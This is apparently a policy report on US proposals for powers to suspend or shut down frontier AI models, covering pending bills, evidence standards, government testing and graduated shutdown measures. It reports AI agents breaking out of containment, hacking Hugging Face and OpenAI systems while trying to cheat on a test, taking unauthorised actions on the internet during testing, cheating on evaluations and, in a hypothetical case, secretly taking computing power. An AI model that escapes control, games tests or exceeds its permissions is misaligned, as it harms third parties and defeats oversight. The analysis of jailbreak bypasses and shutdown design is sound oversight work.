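Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, wanted the bill to address the problem more directly. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported in August that he was seeking new language on containing models and a September committee session to amend the bill.

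### Proposals for access, testing and release blocks

Several other bills would give the government access to new models without clearly giving it the power to stop them. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act, for example, would require developers to give the NSA a model's weights, and the software needed to run it, at least 21 days before release. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) points out that the developer would not need approval to launch or have to fix anything the agency found. The developer could release the model on day 22 even if the NSA had not finished testing.

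A developer that refused access would pay a fine of at least $100,000 for each day the model remained available without the NSA's guidance. That would be about 0.4% of Larch's daily revenue, so Larch might treat the fine as a cost of launching early.

Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 18 September. It would also require that the NSA get access to models before release to assess whether they could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) describes this as a mandatory review. The review would amount to a veto only if the NSA could also refuse permission to release a model.

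Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed in 2025 to put the Energy Department in charge of a federal AI evaluation programme. Developers would have to take part and hand over code, training data and weights on request, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported in September that the two senators were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill.

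The bills also differ over who could change the definition of a covered model. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations as the FRONTIER Act, but the Energy Secretary could change it only with the approval of Congress. Under the FRONTIER Act, Commerce could raise the threshold by regulation but not lower it, so the law could miss equally dangerous models if developers learned to build them with less computing power. Warner's bill would instead cover any model that "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit" high performance at seriously dangerous tasks, in the text published by Senator Warner's office (2026). A new federal board would design the tests. This definition would keep up with the technology better than a fixed number, but a developer might not know whether the law applied until it had nearly finished a model.

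Senate majority leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar were considering a bill that would let the government block the release of models it judged unsafe. Stan, relaying a Reuters report from September, adds that a company could challenge the decision in federal court. Developers would also have a duty of care, requiring them to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophes. The senators had published no text and had not settled how much power the government would have or who would run the safety tests. A power to block releases might not help against a model already on sale, as Fable 5 was.

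The talks had stalled by 29 September. According to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026), Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait for the lame-duck session, between the November election and the new Congress. The same day, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord that relies on internal controls and outside auditors. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators also blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month.

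In October, Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, proposed a separate framework for catastrophic AI risks. On the same day, a House Democrat published a draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Such lawsuits would compensate victims but would rarely stop a model quickly.

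### State laws and the end of the session

State law has been another obstacle to agreement. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan's office cites California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of such laws. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects to this limit on states and to the lack of a channel for whistleblowers to report violations.

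The three areas do not include a duty to be able to shut down a model, so California could probably still pass a new version of SB 1047's shutdown requirement, provided it did not attach audits or reporting duties. The state may want to do so. On 18 September, Governor Gavin Newsom signed an executive order that, among other things, told officials to explore an AI kill switch, according to Mills.

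The sponsors of any federal bill that lapses in January will have to introduce it again.

| Proposal | Main federal power | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu) | Order a shutdown after an incident | Introduced 23 July; still in committee |
| FRONTIER Act (Obernolte and Trahan) | Suspend or restrict a model before a catastrophe | Introduced 23 July; not passed |
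| Secure AI Act (Warner) | Test a model for 21 days before release | Announced 21 July; not passed |
| American AI Security Act (Gottheimer and Lawler) | Review a model before release | Introduced 18 September; not passed |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Evaluate models and demand their weights | Proposed in 2025; not passed |
| Thune-Cruz-Klobuchar draft | Block an unsafe release | Talks stalled in September; not passed |
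| Cantwell framework | Address catastrophic risks | Announced in October; not law |

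## What counts as a finding that a model is dangerous

Every stop power described so far requires an official to find that a particular model is dangerous enough to stop. That finding can rest on any of four facts: the model has a dangerous ability, people can bypass its safeguards, it has already caused harm or escaped control, or its developer has failed to test or secure it. These facts justify different orders, so proving one of them does not necessarily justify a full shutdown.

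### Which order each finding supports

A dangerous ability is a property of a model's weights, so every copy has it, whatever filters the developer puts around the version it sells. Finding such an ability is therefore a good reason to freeze transfers of the weights, tighten their security and make release conditional on safeguards. It does little to justify stopping a model that is already well guarded. Under developers' own policies, crossing a capability threshold likewise leads to more scrutiny or stronger safeguards, according to *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' industry body.

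OpenAI made such a finding about its own model, Astra, on 1 September. Under OpenAI's policy, a model is "Critical" for hacking if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra met this threshold but judged its safeguards good enough for release, with tighter limits on who could use the most advanced hacking abilities.

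A finding that people can bypass a model's safeguards supports an order to repair them, and perhaps to suspend the model until the repair is ready. The existence of a bypass cannot be enough to justify a stop, because testers nearly always find one, and no frontier models would be left on sale. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found a universal bypass for GPT-5.5 in six hours.

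Officials therefore need a measure of severity, and Anthropic points out that nobody has agreed on one. CNAS proposes asking how many kinds of request the bypass unlocks, whether it works in long agent tasks or only in a single exchange, how dangerous the results are, and how many people could obtain it. Anthropic's draft scale is similar but also counts the effort needed to turn a bypass into an attack. On both scales, a bypass scores low for danger if it reveals only what weaker models already offer. CNAS would match the response to the severity, starting with a patch, then limiting access to verified users, and finally closing public access. It does not say how severe a bypass must be to justify each response.

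Actual harm or loss of control supports an order to stop the activity itself, including inside the developer's own laboratories. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* distinguishes a dangerous capability from misalignment, where a model does not behave as its developer and users intend. Better filtering of customers' requests does little about a misaligned model, because the model may do harm without any customer asking for it.

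A finding that the developer failed to test or secure the model is about the company's conduct. It supports an order to do the missing work and to halt the risky activity until that work is done. Officials can make this finding without proving what the model can do, which is useful when nobody has tested it, but a failure to test or secure a weak model is not an emergency.

### The June bypass and the July break-in

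The June order against Anthropic's Fable 5 rested on good evidence of a dangerous ability but weak evidence of a serious bypass. If Anthropic's account is right, the bypass exposed one narrow behaviour that eight other models could reproduce. *‘It’s not a jailbreak’* (Ma, 2026) reports that a cybersecurity chief executive denied the research was a bypass and described it as defensive work. On CNAS's scale, such a narrow bypass would justify a patch, which is how the episode ended.

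The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* gives a better argument for the order. Anthropic had judged Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, too risky for public release. If people could easily bypass Fable's safeguards, the public effectively had Mythos. The reasoning is sound, but it depends on how easily people could bypass them. The government would have done better to get CAISI's opinion of the safeguards before issuing the order. By Anthropic's account, that opinion was very favourable.

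The July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was much more serious. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, and had reduced their safeguards to measure their full ability. The roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

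The agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Agents also broke into OpenAI's internal systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets, such as login credentials. Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had altered its public models or datasets, according to TechRepublic's *Congress Moves on AI Kill Switch After OpenAI Security Incident* (2026). The agents were trying to cheat on the test, but the attack did not improve their scores.

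This was a loss of control. It was also a security failure, because OpenAI had several warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw agents communicating and reaching the internet without permission. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on call decided the test could continue. In early July, the security team rebuilt the affected system, and testing resumed. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the leaders handling the July problem did not know what the other team had seen in May.

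Suspending customer access would not have stopped the model mainly responsible, an internal research model with no customers. The right order would have required OpenAI to stop running that model, secure its weights and run no further tests until the agents were properly isolated. OpenAI did much of this itself. It quarantined the weights and paused some of its largest training runs for two weeks.

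GPT-5.6 Sol, which did have customers, played a smaller part in the attack. Based on tests it ran afterwards, OpenAI believes the safeguards on its commercial models would have prevented the incident. If so, there was little reason to withdraw Sol from the public. A finding that safeguards were bypassed would not have applied to either model, because OpenAI had lowered the safeguards itself.

### What government tests can establish

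Government laboratories are best at measuring hacking ability. In April, Claude Mythos Preview solved 73% of expert-level hacking puzzles, according to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. No model had solved any of that difficulty before April 2025. UK AISI also built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps and took over the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts. UK AISI later reported that a newer version of the model had completed both this simulation and a second one that the earlier version had failed to complete.

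The simulated network had no defenders, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. UK AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended organisations once it was inside their networks. But the model was still improving when it reached the test's limit on computing, so an attacker who used more computing might have got further.

In July CAISI tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. One test gave models 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome and measured how far they got in turning each flaw into an attack. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), GLM-5.2 reached 21% of the possible milestones, compared with 41% for GPT-5.5 and 57% for Mythos Preview. CAISI had switched off the American models' outer safeguards, so these scores can support a finding about the models' abilities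 but not about what ordinary customers can do with them.

CAISI tested GLM-5.2's safeguards separately. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious requests, but it never refused any of ten tasks that involved building an attack for no stated reason. An official who had seen only the first result would have thought the model much safer than it was.

Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, did better than GLM-5.2. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out one week after the model's release. Kimi K3 scored 32% on the browser test but never achieved the most serious result, which lets an attacker run any code on the target. The leading models achieved it for about 20 of the 41 flaws. On the simulated network, Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and succeeded completely in one of ten attempts. The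 two institutes could run only some of their usual tests because of how the model was hosted.

The biological evidence is weaker. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered more sensitive biology questions than American models did, and in more detail, but it did not check whether the answers were right. SecureBio, a non-governmental group, tested GPT-5.6 Sol before release with OpenAI's biological filters switched off. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* says that Sol scored higher on three benchmarks than any model the group had previously tested. But written questions leave out much of the difficulty of making a weapon, such as obtaining materials and doing the laboratory work, a criticism that Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* makes of such tests generally. In *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, SecureBio expects dangerous biological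 ability to emerge gradually, without a single clear line. An official would therefore have to decide how much help a model can give before it counts as dangerous.

Tests of how a model behaves can give conflicting results. OpenAI built a simulation based on the July incident to see whether its models would attack the surrounding systems when they could not solve a task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of tests without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Four weeks later, UK AISI reported that Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Both results may be correct, since the scenarios differed, but a government that had seen only OpenAI's would have underestimated the risk.

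### The case for a stop, premise by premise

The argument for stopping a model has four premises:

1. The model's abilities could cause grave harm.
2. Stopping this model would reduce that harm.
3. Officials can know both of these things in time.
4. The stop would cost less than the harm it prevents.

A model that succeeds in a simulation may not be able to do grave harm to a well-defended target. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security testing company Irregular, found a meaningful risk to real systems but no successful attacks on fully hardened ones. OpenAI, however, reported that Astra had broken out of a hardened browser and run commands on the computer underneath. The testers may have used different targets or meant different things by "hardened". Either way, an attacker can do grave harm without defeating the best defences, because many important organisations don't have them. The claim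 that models can do grave harm is fairly well supported for hacking but much less so for biology.

#### Would attackers just use another model?

The most important objection is that stopping one model achieves little if an attacker can get the same help elsewhere. Maldonado argues in *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* that before restricting an American model, the government should have to show that open-weight and foreign models do not already offer the same ability. If they do, users may move to models that no American authority can patch, monitor or switch off.

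The alternatives may also have weaker safeguards. In July the research group FAR.AI estimated what it would cost an attacker to reliably bypass the safeguards of four leading models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the costs varied more than a hundredfold and that Fable 5 was one of the two models that withstood every attack. Fable 5 had received its extra classifier by then, so these results don't show how strong its safeguards were on the day of the order.

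The availability of substitutes was a good objection to the June order, because much weaker models could reproduce what the bypass had revealed. It is less convincing when the danger comes from a leading model's best abilities, which Kimi K3 could not match in July. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that open-weight models trail the leading closed ones by four to seven months at hacking, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. The institute does not know whether open-weight models will repeat Mythos Preview's sudden improvement as quickly.

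A stop might therefore gain a few months, which are valuable only if somebody uses them to repair vulnerable systems. UK AISI describes the gap as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare. The June order initially took Mythos 5 away from those defenders too. A government that wants to use the gap should give trusted defenders access during the stop, as the Commerce Department began to do two weeks later.

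A rival American model is a weaker excuse than an open-weight one, because the government can stop the rival as well. The whole objection largely fails when a model has escaped control. If agents running on Larch's model Heron are attacking a hospital, switching Heron off removes what is directing the attack, even if another company has an equally capable model.

#### Can officials know in time?

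In July, OpenAI did not learn that its agents had breached Hugging Face until about a week after it happened, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). An official who relied on OpenAI for this information would have learned of the breach no sooner.

Outside investigators from METR were slower still, publishing five weeks after OpenAI disclosed the incident. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices, received more than a thousand transcripts and used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they called "often-unreliable".

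Officials can learn about abilities faster, as the one-week assessment of Kimi K3 shows, but what they learn soon goes out of date. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, UK AISI estimated in February that the length of hacking tasks models could reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and two models have since beaten that trend. Both scored close to 100% on some of the tests, so those tests have little room to measure stronger models. UK AISI also found models cheating in all its hacking evaluations, so a high score does not always mean that a model did the task as intended.

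#### Is stopping cheaper than the harm?

Maldonado notes British lawmakers' concern that hospitals, companies and researchers were using Fable 5 when it went offline. She also expects businesses to spend more on backup systems, or to hesitate before relying on the best American models. Stopping a model can also hurt people defending against cyberattacks. When Hugging Face tried to use leading AI models to analyse more than 17,000 events from the July attack, the models' safety filters blocked some of the work, according to the cybersecurity news site The Record. Losing access to the models entirely would have hindered the analysis more.

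Maldonado is right that the government should compare a shutdown with narrower remedies as well as with doing nothing. A shutdown can be better than doing nothing and still be the wrong order if a filter would have prevented most of the same harm with far fewer drawbacks.

### An example with invented numbers

All the numbers in this example are invented. Officials discover a bypass in Heron. They think there is a 2% chance each month that someone will use it for an attack that causes $50 billion in damage. The expected harm is 0.02 × $50 billion, or $1 billion a month. Suspending Heron for a month would cost Larch and its customers $400 million. Larch could instead install a filter that removes 80% of the added risk, at a cost of $50 million a month in blocked harmless requests and other disruption.

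If *s* is the share of the harm that attackers would cause anyway with other models, the suspension prevents (1 − *s*) × $1 billion of expected harm, and the filter prevents 80% of that amount.

| Share of harm that substitutes would cause anyway | Expected harm prevented by suspension | Net benefit of suspension | Net benefit of filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $1,000 million | $600 million | $750 million |
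| 30% | $700 million | $300 million | $510 million |
| 60% | $400 million | $0 | $270 million |
| 90% | $100 million | −$300 million | $30 million |

The suspension is not worthwhile if substitutes would cause more than 60% of the harm. The filter is better than the suspension in every row. Even with no substitutes, moving from the filter to a suspension would prevent another $200 million of harm but cost another $350 million. The suspension would be better in that row only if the filter removed less than 65% of the risk. A suspension could also make sense for the few days or weeks Larch needed to build the filter.

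The table probably understates the case for the suspension a little, because it treats the cost of losing Heron as fixed. If attackers can easily switch to another model, many customers can too, which lowers that cost.

The 2% chance is the least reliable number in the calculation. If the true chance were 0.5%, the expected harm would be $250 million and the suspension would cost more than it saved in every row. Officials could not use any test described above to determine which figure was right. The calculation is still useful because officials have to state their assumptions about substitutes and the remedy they rejected.

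### Provisional findings, secret evidence and who should judge

Officials may have to act before they finish testing. A provisional finding, which the FRONTIER Act would allow, is reasonable when a suspension is easy to reverse and the feared attack is not. But a suspension harms customers even if the finding later proves wrong, so the finding should expire quickly, and officials should state what evidence would confirm or refute it. In June, officials could have asked whether other models reproduced the result. CNAS recommends that CAISI and the NSA set up a permanent process for repeating a reported bypass, trying it on other companies' models and rating its severity.

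Some of the evidence has to stay secret, because publishing a working bypass would help attackers and publishing intelligence about a foreign customer could expose its source. Officials can still publish a severity rating and the general kind of test behind it, much as the software industry publishes scores for security flaws. The trend may be towards less openness. The Center for AI Safety relays reports that, days after the June executive order, officials told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations. CAISI has since published its assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, but both are Chinese models. Secrecy also makes the argument about substitutes hard to settle, since outsiders cannot try an undisclosed bypass on other models.

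No one who could judge whether a model is dangerous is ideal for the role. The developer knows the most but loses money if it finds its own model dangerous. Perez treats whose knowledge counts as a separate question from what evidence is enough. For example, OpenAI's engineers had important evidence in May, but it did not reach the people who needed it in July. A law could let such engineers report directly to a government tester.

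The NSA has the hacking expertise, but it may also want the models for itself. According to the Center for AI Safety, the Financial Times reported that the NSA was using Mythos to carry out cyberattacks. METR is independent of the government and took no fee from OpenAI, but it needed the company's invitation, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's report.

CAISI seems the best choice to test models, because it can already compare American models with foreign ones. It should not also decide whether to stop a model, because a testing laboratory is not equipped to weigh the effects on customers and foreign policy. The official who decides should have CAISI's written result beforehand or, in an emergency, within a few days afterward. This separation would be imperfect while CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which issued the June order.

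Government testers also need to secure their own laboratories. In late July, agents that UK AISI was testing took unauthorised action on the live internet in 19 instances across 122 attempts, according to the institute's technical paper, as quoted by the software developer Simon Willison. Some of these actions targeted real people and organisations, though the institute knows of no resulting harm. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the models were Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The incident was evidence about how both models behave, but UK AISI was responsible for the failure to contain them. Any order based on that failure should have gone to the institute, not to Anthropic or OpenAI.

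## Suspending commercial access and halting other deployments

Paying customers are the easiest users of a model to cut off, because they depend on servers that the developer or a cloud company controls. In June 2026, Anthropic and Amazon took less than five hours to end access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Use is harder to stop when customers hold their own copy of the model, when users work for the developer or the government, or when an agent is already halfway through a job.

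### Who can switch off each use

The table covers eight uses of Heron, a model from the imaginary company Larch. The times are estimates, though the June shutdown supports the ones for hosted access.

| Where Heron runs | Who can switch it off | How fast | What breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer app | Larch | Minutes to hours | Unfinished conversations; most people can use another chatbot |
| Programming interface, through which other companies' software sends requests | Larch | Minutes to hours | Every product that still asks for Heron by name |
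| Cloud resale | The cloud company, or Larch where it runs the servers | Hours | The same products, including some whose makers Larch has never dealt with |
| Private installation | The customer's staff | Days, or longer if they refuse | Whatever the customer has built around it |
| Government agencies | Larch or a cloud company for hosted access; the agency for its own copy | Hours if hosted; otherwise when the agency chooses | Security and intelligence work, among other things |
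| Trusted-partner scheme | Larch, account by account | Hours | The search for flaws in partners' own systems |
| Internal deployment | Larch's managers | Hours | Coding, research and repairs to Heron itself |
| Agent in the middle of a task | Whoever runs the agent's software, and the owners of the tools it uses | Seconds for the model; longer for actions under way | Half-finished jobs |

Anthropic's status page announced the June suspension about three and a half hours after the government's letter arrived, if the 12:50 a.m. timestamp in Pulsetic's *We've suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026) is in universal time. Amazon's notice, preserved in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026), followed 36 minutes later. Both records list the incident as minor, which was reasonable because the models were less than four days old.

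Suspending Fable disrupted products that other companies had built on it. GitLab's *Duo* (2026), an incident ticket from a company that makes tools for programmers, describes errors for everyone who had picked Fable in its chat assistant. The errors continued until engineers removed the model, and users had to choose another one by hand. At the web-hosting company Netlify, requests to Fable were still failing 11 hours after the letter, according to Pingoru's *AI Gateway* (2026). Netlify marked the incident resolved on 15 June, more than two weeks before Fable returned, so "resolved" presumably meant only that the errors had stopped. An automated system set to use a suspended model may simply fail if no one is there to choose another.

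For copies it cannot reach, Larch can require by contract that anyone holding the weights obey a shutdown, as O'Brien and colleagues recommended in 2023. They also recommended a direct line between law enforcement and cloud companies, which know who is renting their chips. That would help when officials can see the harm but don't know who is running the model.

Agents need the most care, because stopping one suddenly can do damage. Perez compares this to shutting down a chemical plant, which operators do in a set order because an abrupt shutdown can cause the leak they are trying to prevent. He distinguishes hard stops, which revoke an agent's identity and authorisations, from soft stops, which reduce its permissions or its access to tools.

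Suppose a bank's agent, built on Heron, is moving customer accounts to a new database. If Larch cuts off the model halfway, some accounts may be in both databases and others in neither. A soft stop would give the agent no new work, let it finish or undo the current batch, and only then disconnect it. If the agent is attacking another company, though, an immediate cutoff is better, because a half-finished job does less harm than letting the attack continue. The bank should revoke the agent's passwords and keys at the same moment Larch cuts off the model, because programs the agent has already started can keep running.

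### What a ban on commercial access misses

If Larch were ordered only to suspend commercial access, the last four uses in the table could continue. Government agencies might argue that their use is official, not commercial. Trusted partners may receive the model for testing or defence, perhaps without paying. Larch's engineers are not customers. A customer's agent would lose access to the model, but programs it had already started might keep running, and agents working for Larch would still have access to it.

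These users may also have the least restricted versions of the model. Anthropic's Glasswing partners, for example, had access to Mythos 5 without Fable's classifiers. Developers often give their own staff even less restricted versions. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes "helpful-only" models, which developers design to comply with any request and use for research. An internal system may also be able to change the company's code, start training runs and direct other AI systems, which a public chatbot cannot do.

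That is a strong reason to include internal deployment in an order. Another is that outsiders are unlikely to notice a problem. When a public model misbehaves, users complain and journalists write about it, but nobody outside the company sees an internal model. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) adds that the next generation of internal systems will probably be more capable than anything on the market. Kwon and Casper also argue that internal use shapes later products, because developers use their best models to build the next ones. A ban limited to customer access would let Larch keep using Heron to train its successor.

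There are also serious arguments against including internal use. Larch knows its staff and can supervise them, so the risk of misuse is lower than with the public. Staff also need to run Heron to repair it. Anthropic could hardly have tested its new classifier in June without running Fable. A halt could disrupt the rest of the company, since Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that AI writes about 90% of the company's code, according to Kwon and Casper. The disruption would be smaller if staff could switch to an older model, as most of Anthropic's customers did.

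Another objection is that officials may not know what they are stopping. California's SB 53 requires developers to send the state quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use, but not the test data behind them. Developers can also keep retraining an internal model without assigning the version numbers that customers expect, so Larch and the government might disagree about whether last week's Heron is the one named in the order. Engineers might also be slower to report a problem if doing so could shut down their company's own research.

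What the order should stop depends on the danger. If customers have found a way around Heron's filters, stopping Larch's engineers from using the model achieves little and delays the repair. If Heron has escaped its developer's control, as OpenAI's agents did in July, the order should mainly stop internal use. Even then, it should allow named staff to run the model for diagnosis and repair, on machines with no outside connection and with complete logs. Larch could abuse that exception by calling ordinary work "repair", so an inspector would need access to the logs.

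### From blocking a topic to full shutdown

Many dangers require less than a shutdown. O'Brien and colleagues introduced the graduated approach in 2023, adapting it from the way companies respond to cyberattacks. They took much of their list of measures from earlier work by Shevlane and colleagues, and mainly added a procedure for choosing a measure and carrying it out.

The mildest measure is to block a topic. Larch could filter out viral genome sequences, for example, and leave the rest of Heron alone. Anthropic's June classifier was this kind of measure.

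Limiting how many requests each customer can send is a little stronger, because it affects everyone. In one of O'Brien and colleagues' hypothetical cases, a company raises its hourly limit and people start building agents that never have to pause, some of which run a campaign to destabilise a small country's government. The company then restores the old limit for everyone except approved customers, such as emergency services. Such limits work against harms that require many requests, but they are nearly useless when one answer is enough, as it might be with the design of a pathogen.

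Larch could instead restrict who uses Heron, either by barring known offenders or by admitting only approved users. To do this well, it would need to know who its users are, but it may not know who is using an app that another company has built on Heron.

Falling back to an older model ends everyone's access to Heron but keeps most services running. But the older model may have the same fault. In another invented case, a company discovers that its model has been secretly taking computing power from other users, and refuses to restore earlier versions until it has tested them for the same behaviour.

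Full shutdown is the strongest measure. It can mean taking the model off the market, forbidding its return until independent reviewers approve, cutting power to the servers, or destroying the model.

O'Brien and colleagues divide the procedure into preparation, monitoring, execution and recovery, and much of their advice concerns preparation. A developer should keep control of access to its model, set up a team that watches for trouble around the clock, and decide in advance what evidence triggers which measure and who may act on it. In the case of the stolen computing power, the chief executive is asleep at 5 a.m., so the head of the security team consults the plan and shuts the model down without asking. If Anthropic had had such a plan, the dispute over whether officials could reach Amodei on 12 June would have mattered less.

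They also expected companies to hesitate, because customers who lose a model may move to a competitor and not come back. Their remedies include contracts that excuse the developer from its usual service guarantees during an emergency, and a shared insurance fund like those of shipowners. A government order removes some of the hesitation because the developer has no choice, but customers may still leave.

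O'Brien and colleagues wrote mainly for developers. After the June shutdown, Maldonado applied a similar idea to governments in a piece for the Center for Data Innovation. Under Maldonado's proposal, officials would first tell the developer about a bypass in confidence and give it a fixed period to fix the fault and verify the fix. If that failed, they could require extra safeguards around the dangerous behaviour or limit the most capable models to approved users. They would order a global shutdown only for a credible risk of catastrophic harm. The developer would get written notice, a chance to respond and a right of appeal.

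Maldonado is half right that the way the June dispute ended proves narrower options existed. Anthropic already had a list of trusted organisations in the spring, so officials could have limited Mythos 5 to approved users on the first day. But the classifier that brought Fable back did not exist on 12 June, and Anthropic needed up to two and a half weeks to train and test it. Setting a fixed period for repairs does not settle what the public may do with the model in the meantime. People can keep using it as before if the bypass is minor, but for a serious one the government would need to impose a temporary restriction from the start.

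The main objection to partial measures is that they fail if people can get around them. O'Brien and colleagues illustrate this in their remaining hypothetical case. Attackers use a powerful leaked model to produce new bypasses for a better model faster than its developer can fix them. The developer considers keeping access open for approved customers but decides that attackers could break into their accounts, so it shuts the model down for everyone.

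The objection is strongest against topic filters, which work only until someone finds a way around them. Rate limits and approved lists apply to accounts, so a cleverly worded request can't bypass them, though a stolen password might. When filters fail, the natural next step is therefore to restrict users. A full shutdown is necessary only if accounts are insecure too or the model itself is misbehaving. A government could write this into its order, so that access would automatically narrow to the approved list if testers kept finding serious new bypasses faster than Larch could fix them.

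### How often anyone stops a harmful system

Perez has tried to measure how often harmful AI systems are stopped in practice, using the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue run by a non-profit. The May 2026 version contained 1,480 incidents going back to 2003. Perez used 80 of them to develop his questions. He then had two AI systems, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classify the other 1,400, and resolved their disagreements under rules he had set beforehand. He excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm, which left 1,213.

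In 972 of these, or 80%, nothing stopped the system, by Perez's strict count. For example, after a security robot ran into a small child at a shopping mall in 2016, the mall took its robots out of service within days, but Perez records no stop because the harm was already over.

The other 241 incidents did involve a stop:

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A decision by a company or other private organisation | 76 |
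| An order from a government agency or executive | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A cut-off by a platform or cloud company | 34 |
| An automatic cut-off inside the system | 32 |

Perez also asked why nothing had stopped the other systems. In 340 cases, somebody could have stopped the system but did not. In the remaining 632, a stop was possible in principle, but Perez judged that legal or institutional means were missing in 506 cases and technical means in 126. But for systems that acted largely on their own, technical means were missing in 30 of 35 cases.

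The finding about legal power fits hosted models well, because Larch can close accounts within hours and the open question is who has the legal power to make it do so. The finding about autonomous systems is much weaker evidence about AI agents, because only six of the 30 cases with a technical gap involved software agents, while 15 involved vehicles and eight involved robots.

The classifications are also uncertain. Claude and Codex agreed in about 80% of cases on what had stopped a system, but in only 60% on whether a stop had been feasible. Perez rechecked 24 of the harder cases on which they agreed and reclassified five. He has no measure of agreement for the split between legal and technical gaps, which also depends heavily on one of his rules. He counted deepfakes and similar content spread through platforms as legal gaps, although he accepts that nobody can reliably screen such content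 in advance. A reader who thinks the technical problem matters more would classify many of those cases as technical gaps.

The database also covers only reported incidents, and people are less likely to report a harm that somebody quietly prevented. Many of its entries are deepfakes, defamation or biased decisions, for which no government would shut down a frontier model. So the 80% figure doesn't predict how often a government would fail to stop a dangerous model. The study is better evidence that harmful systems, when they are stopped, are usually stopped by an institution and seldom by an automatic switch.

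### A hospital that depends on Heron

Suppose a hospital uses the AI model Heron to draft letters, sort requests for scans by urgency and, as an agent, reorder drugs. On a Friday evening the government suspends Heron because people have found a way to make it help with pathogens. The details and numbers are invented.

The hospital can delay the letters but not the scans. It receives 40 requests an hour, and a clinician needs three minutes to sort each one by hand, so it needs two clinicians doing nothing else. It must take them off other work unless it has a day's notice to call in others.

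O'Brien and colleagues recommend that developers keep records of their safety-critical customers and contact them first. A government could build on this by ending public access at once but letting hospitals keep access for another 24 hours. The extra day would add little danger if Larch could reliably tell hospital accounts from all others.

The hospital's fallback could be an older version of Heron, a rival's model, ordinary software or its own staff. O'Brien and colleagues would require a backup plan in the contract, but warn that customers may not keep a working one. An older model might rank scans differently, so the hospital should compare the two before an emergency. Two clinicians with a printed list may be the safest backup, if they have practised.

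The government could also exempt the hospital. The exemption might cover only scan requests sent on a fixed form from named accounts, with a full log and an end date. This would suit a finding about pathogens, because a fixed form makes it hard to ask about them. The hospital would have to protect its accounts well, since an attacker who broke into one would try to get around the form.

An exemption would be a mistake if the problem was Heron's own behaviour. In O'Brien and colleagues' case of the stolen computing power, approved customers keep their access at first, and about 15% of their requests still get irrelevant answers. At this hospital, that would mean six requests an hour sorted using irrelevant answers.

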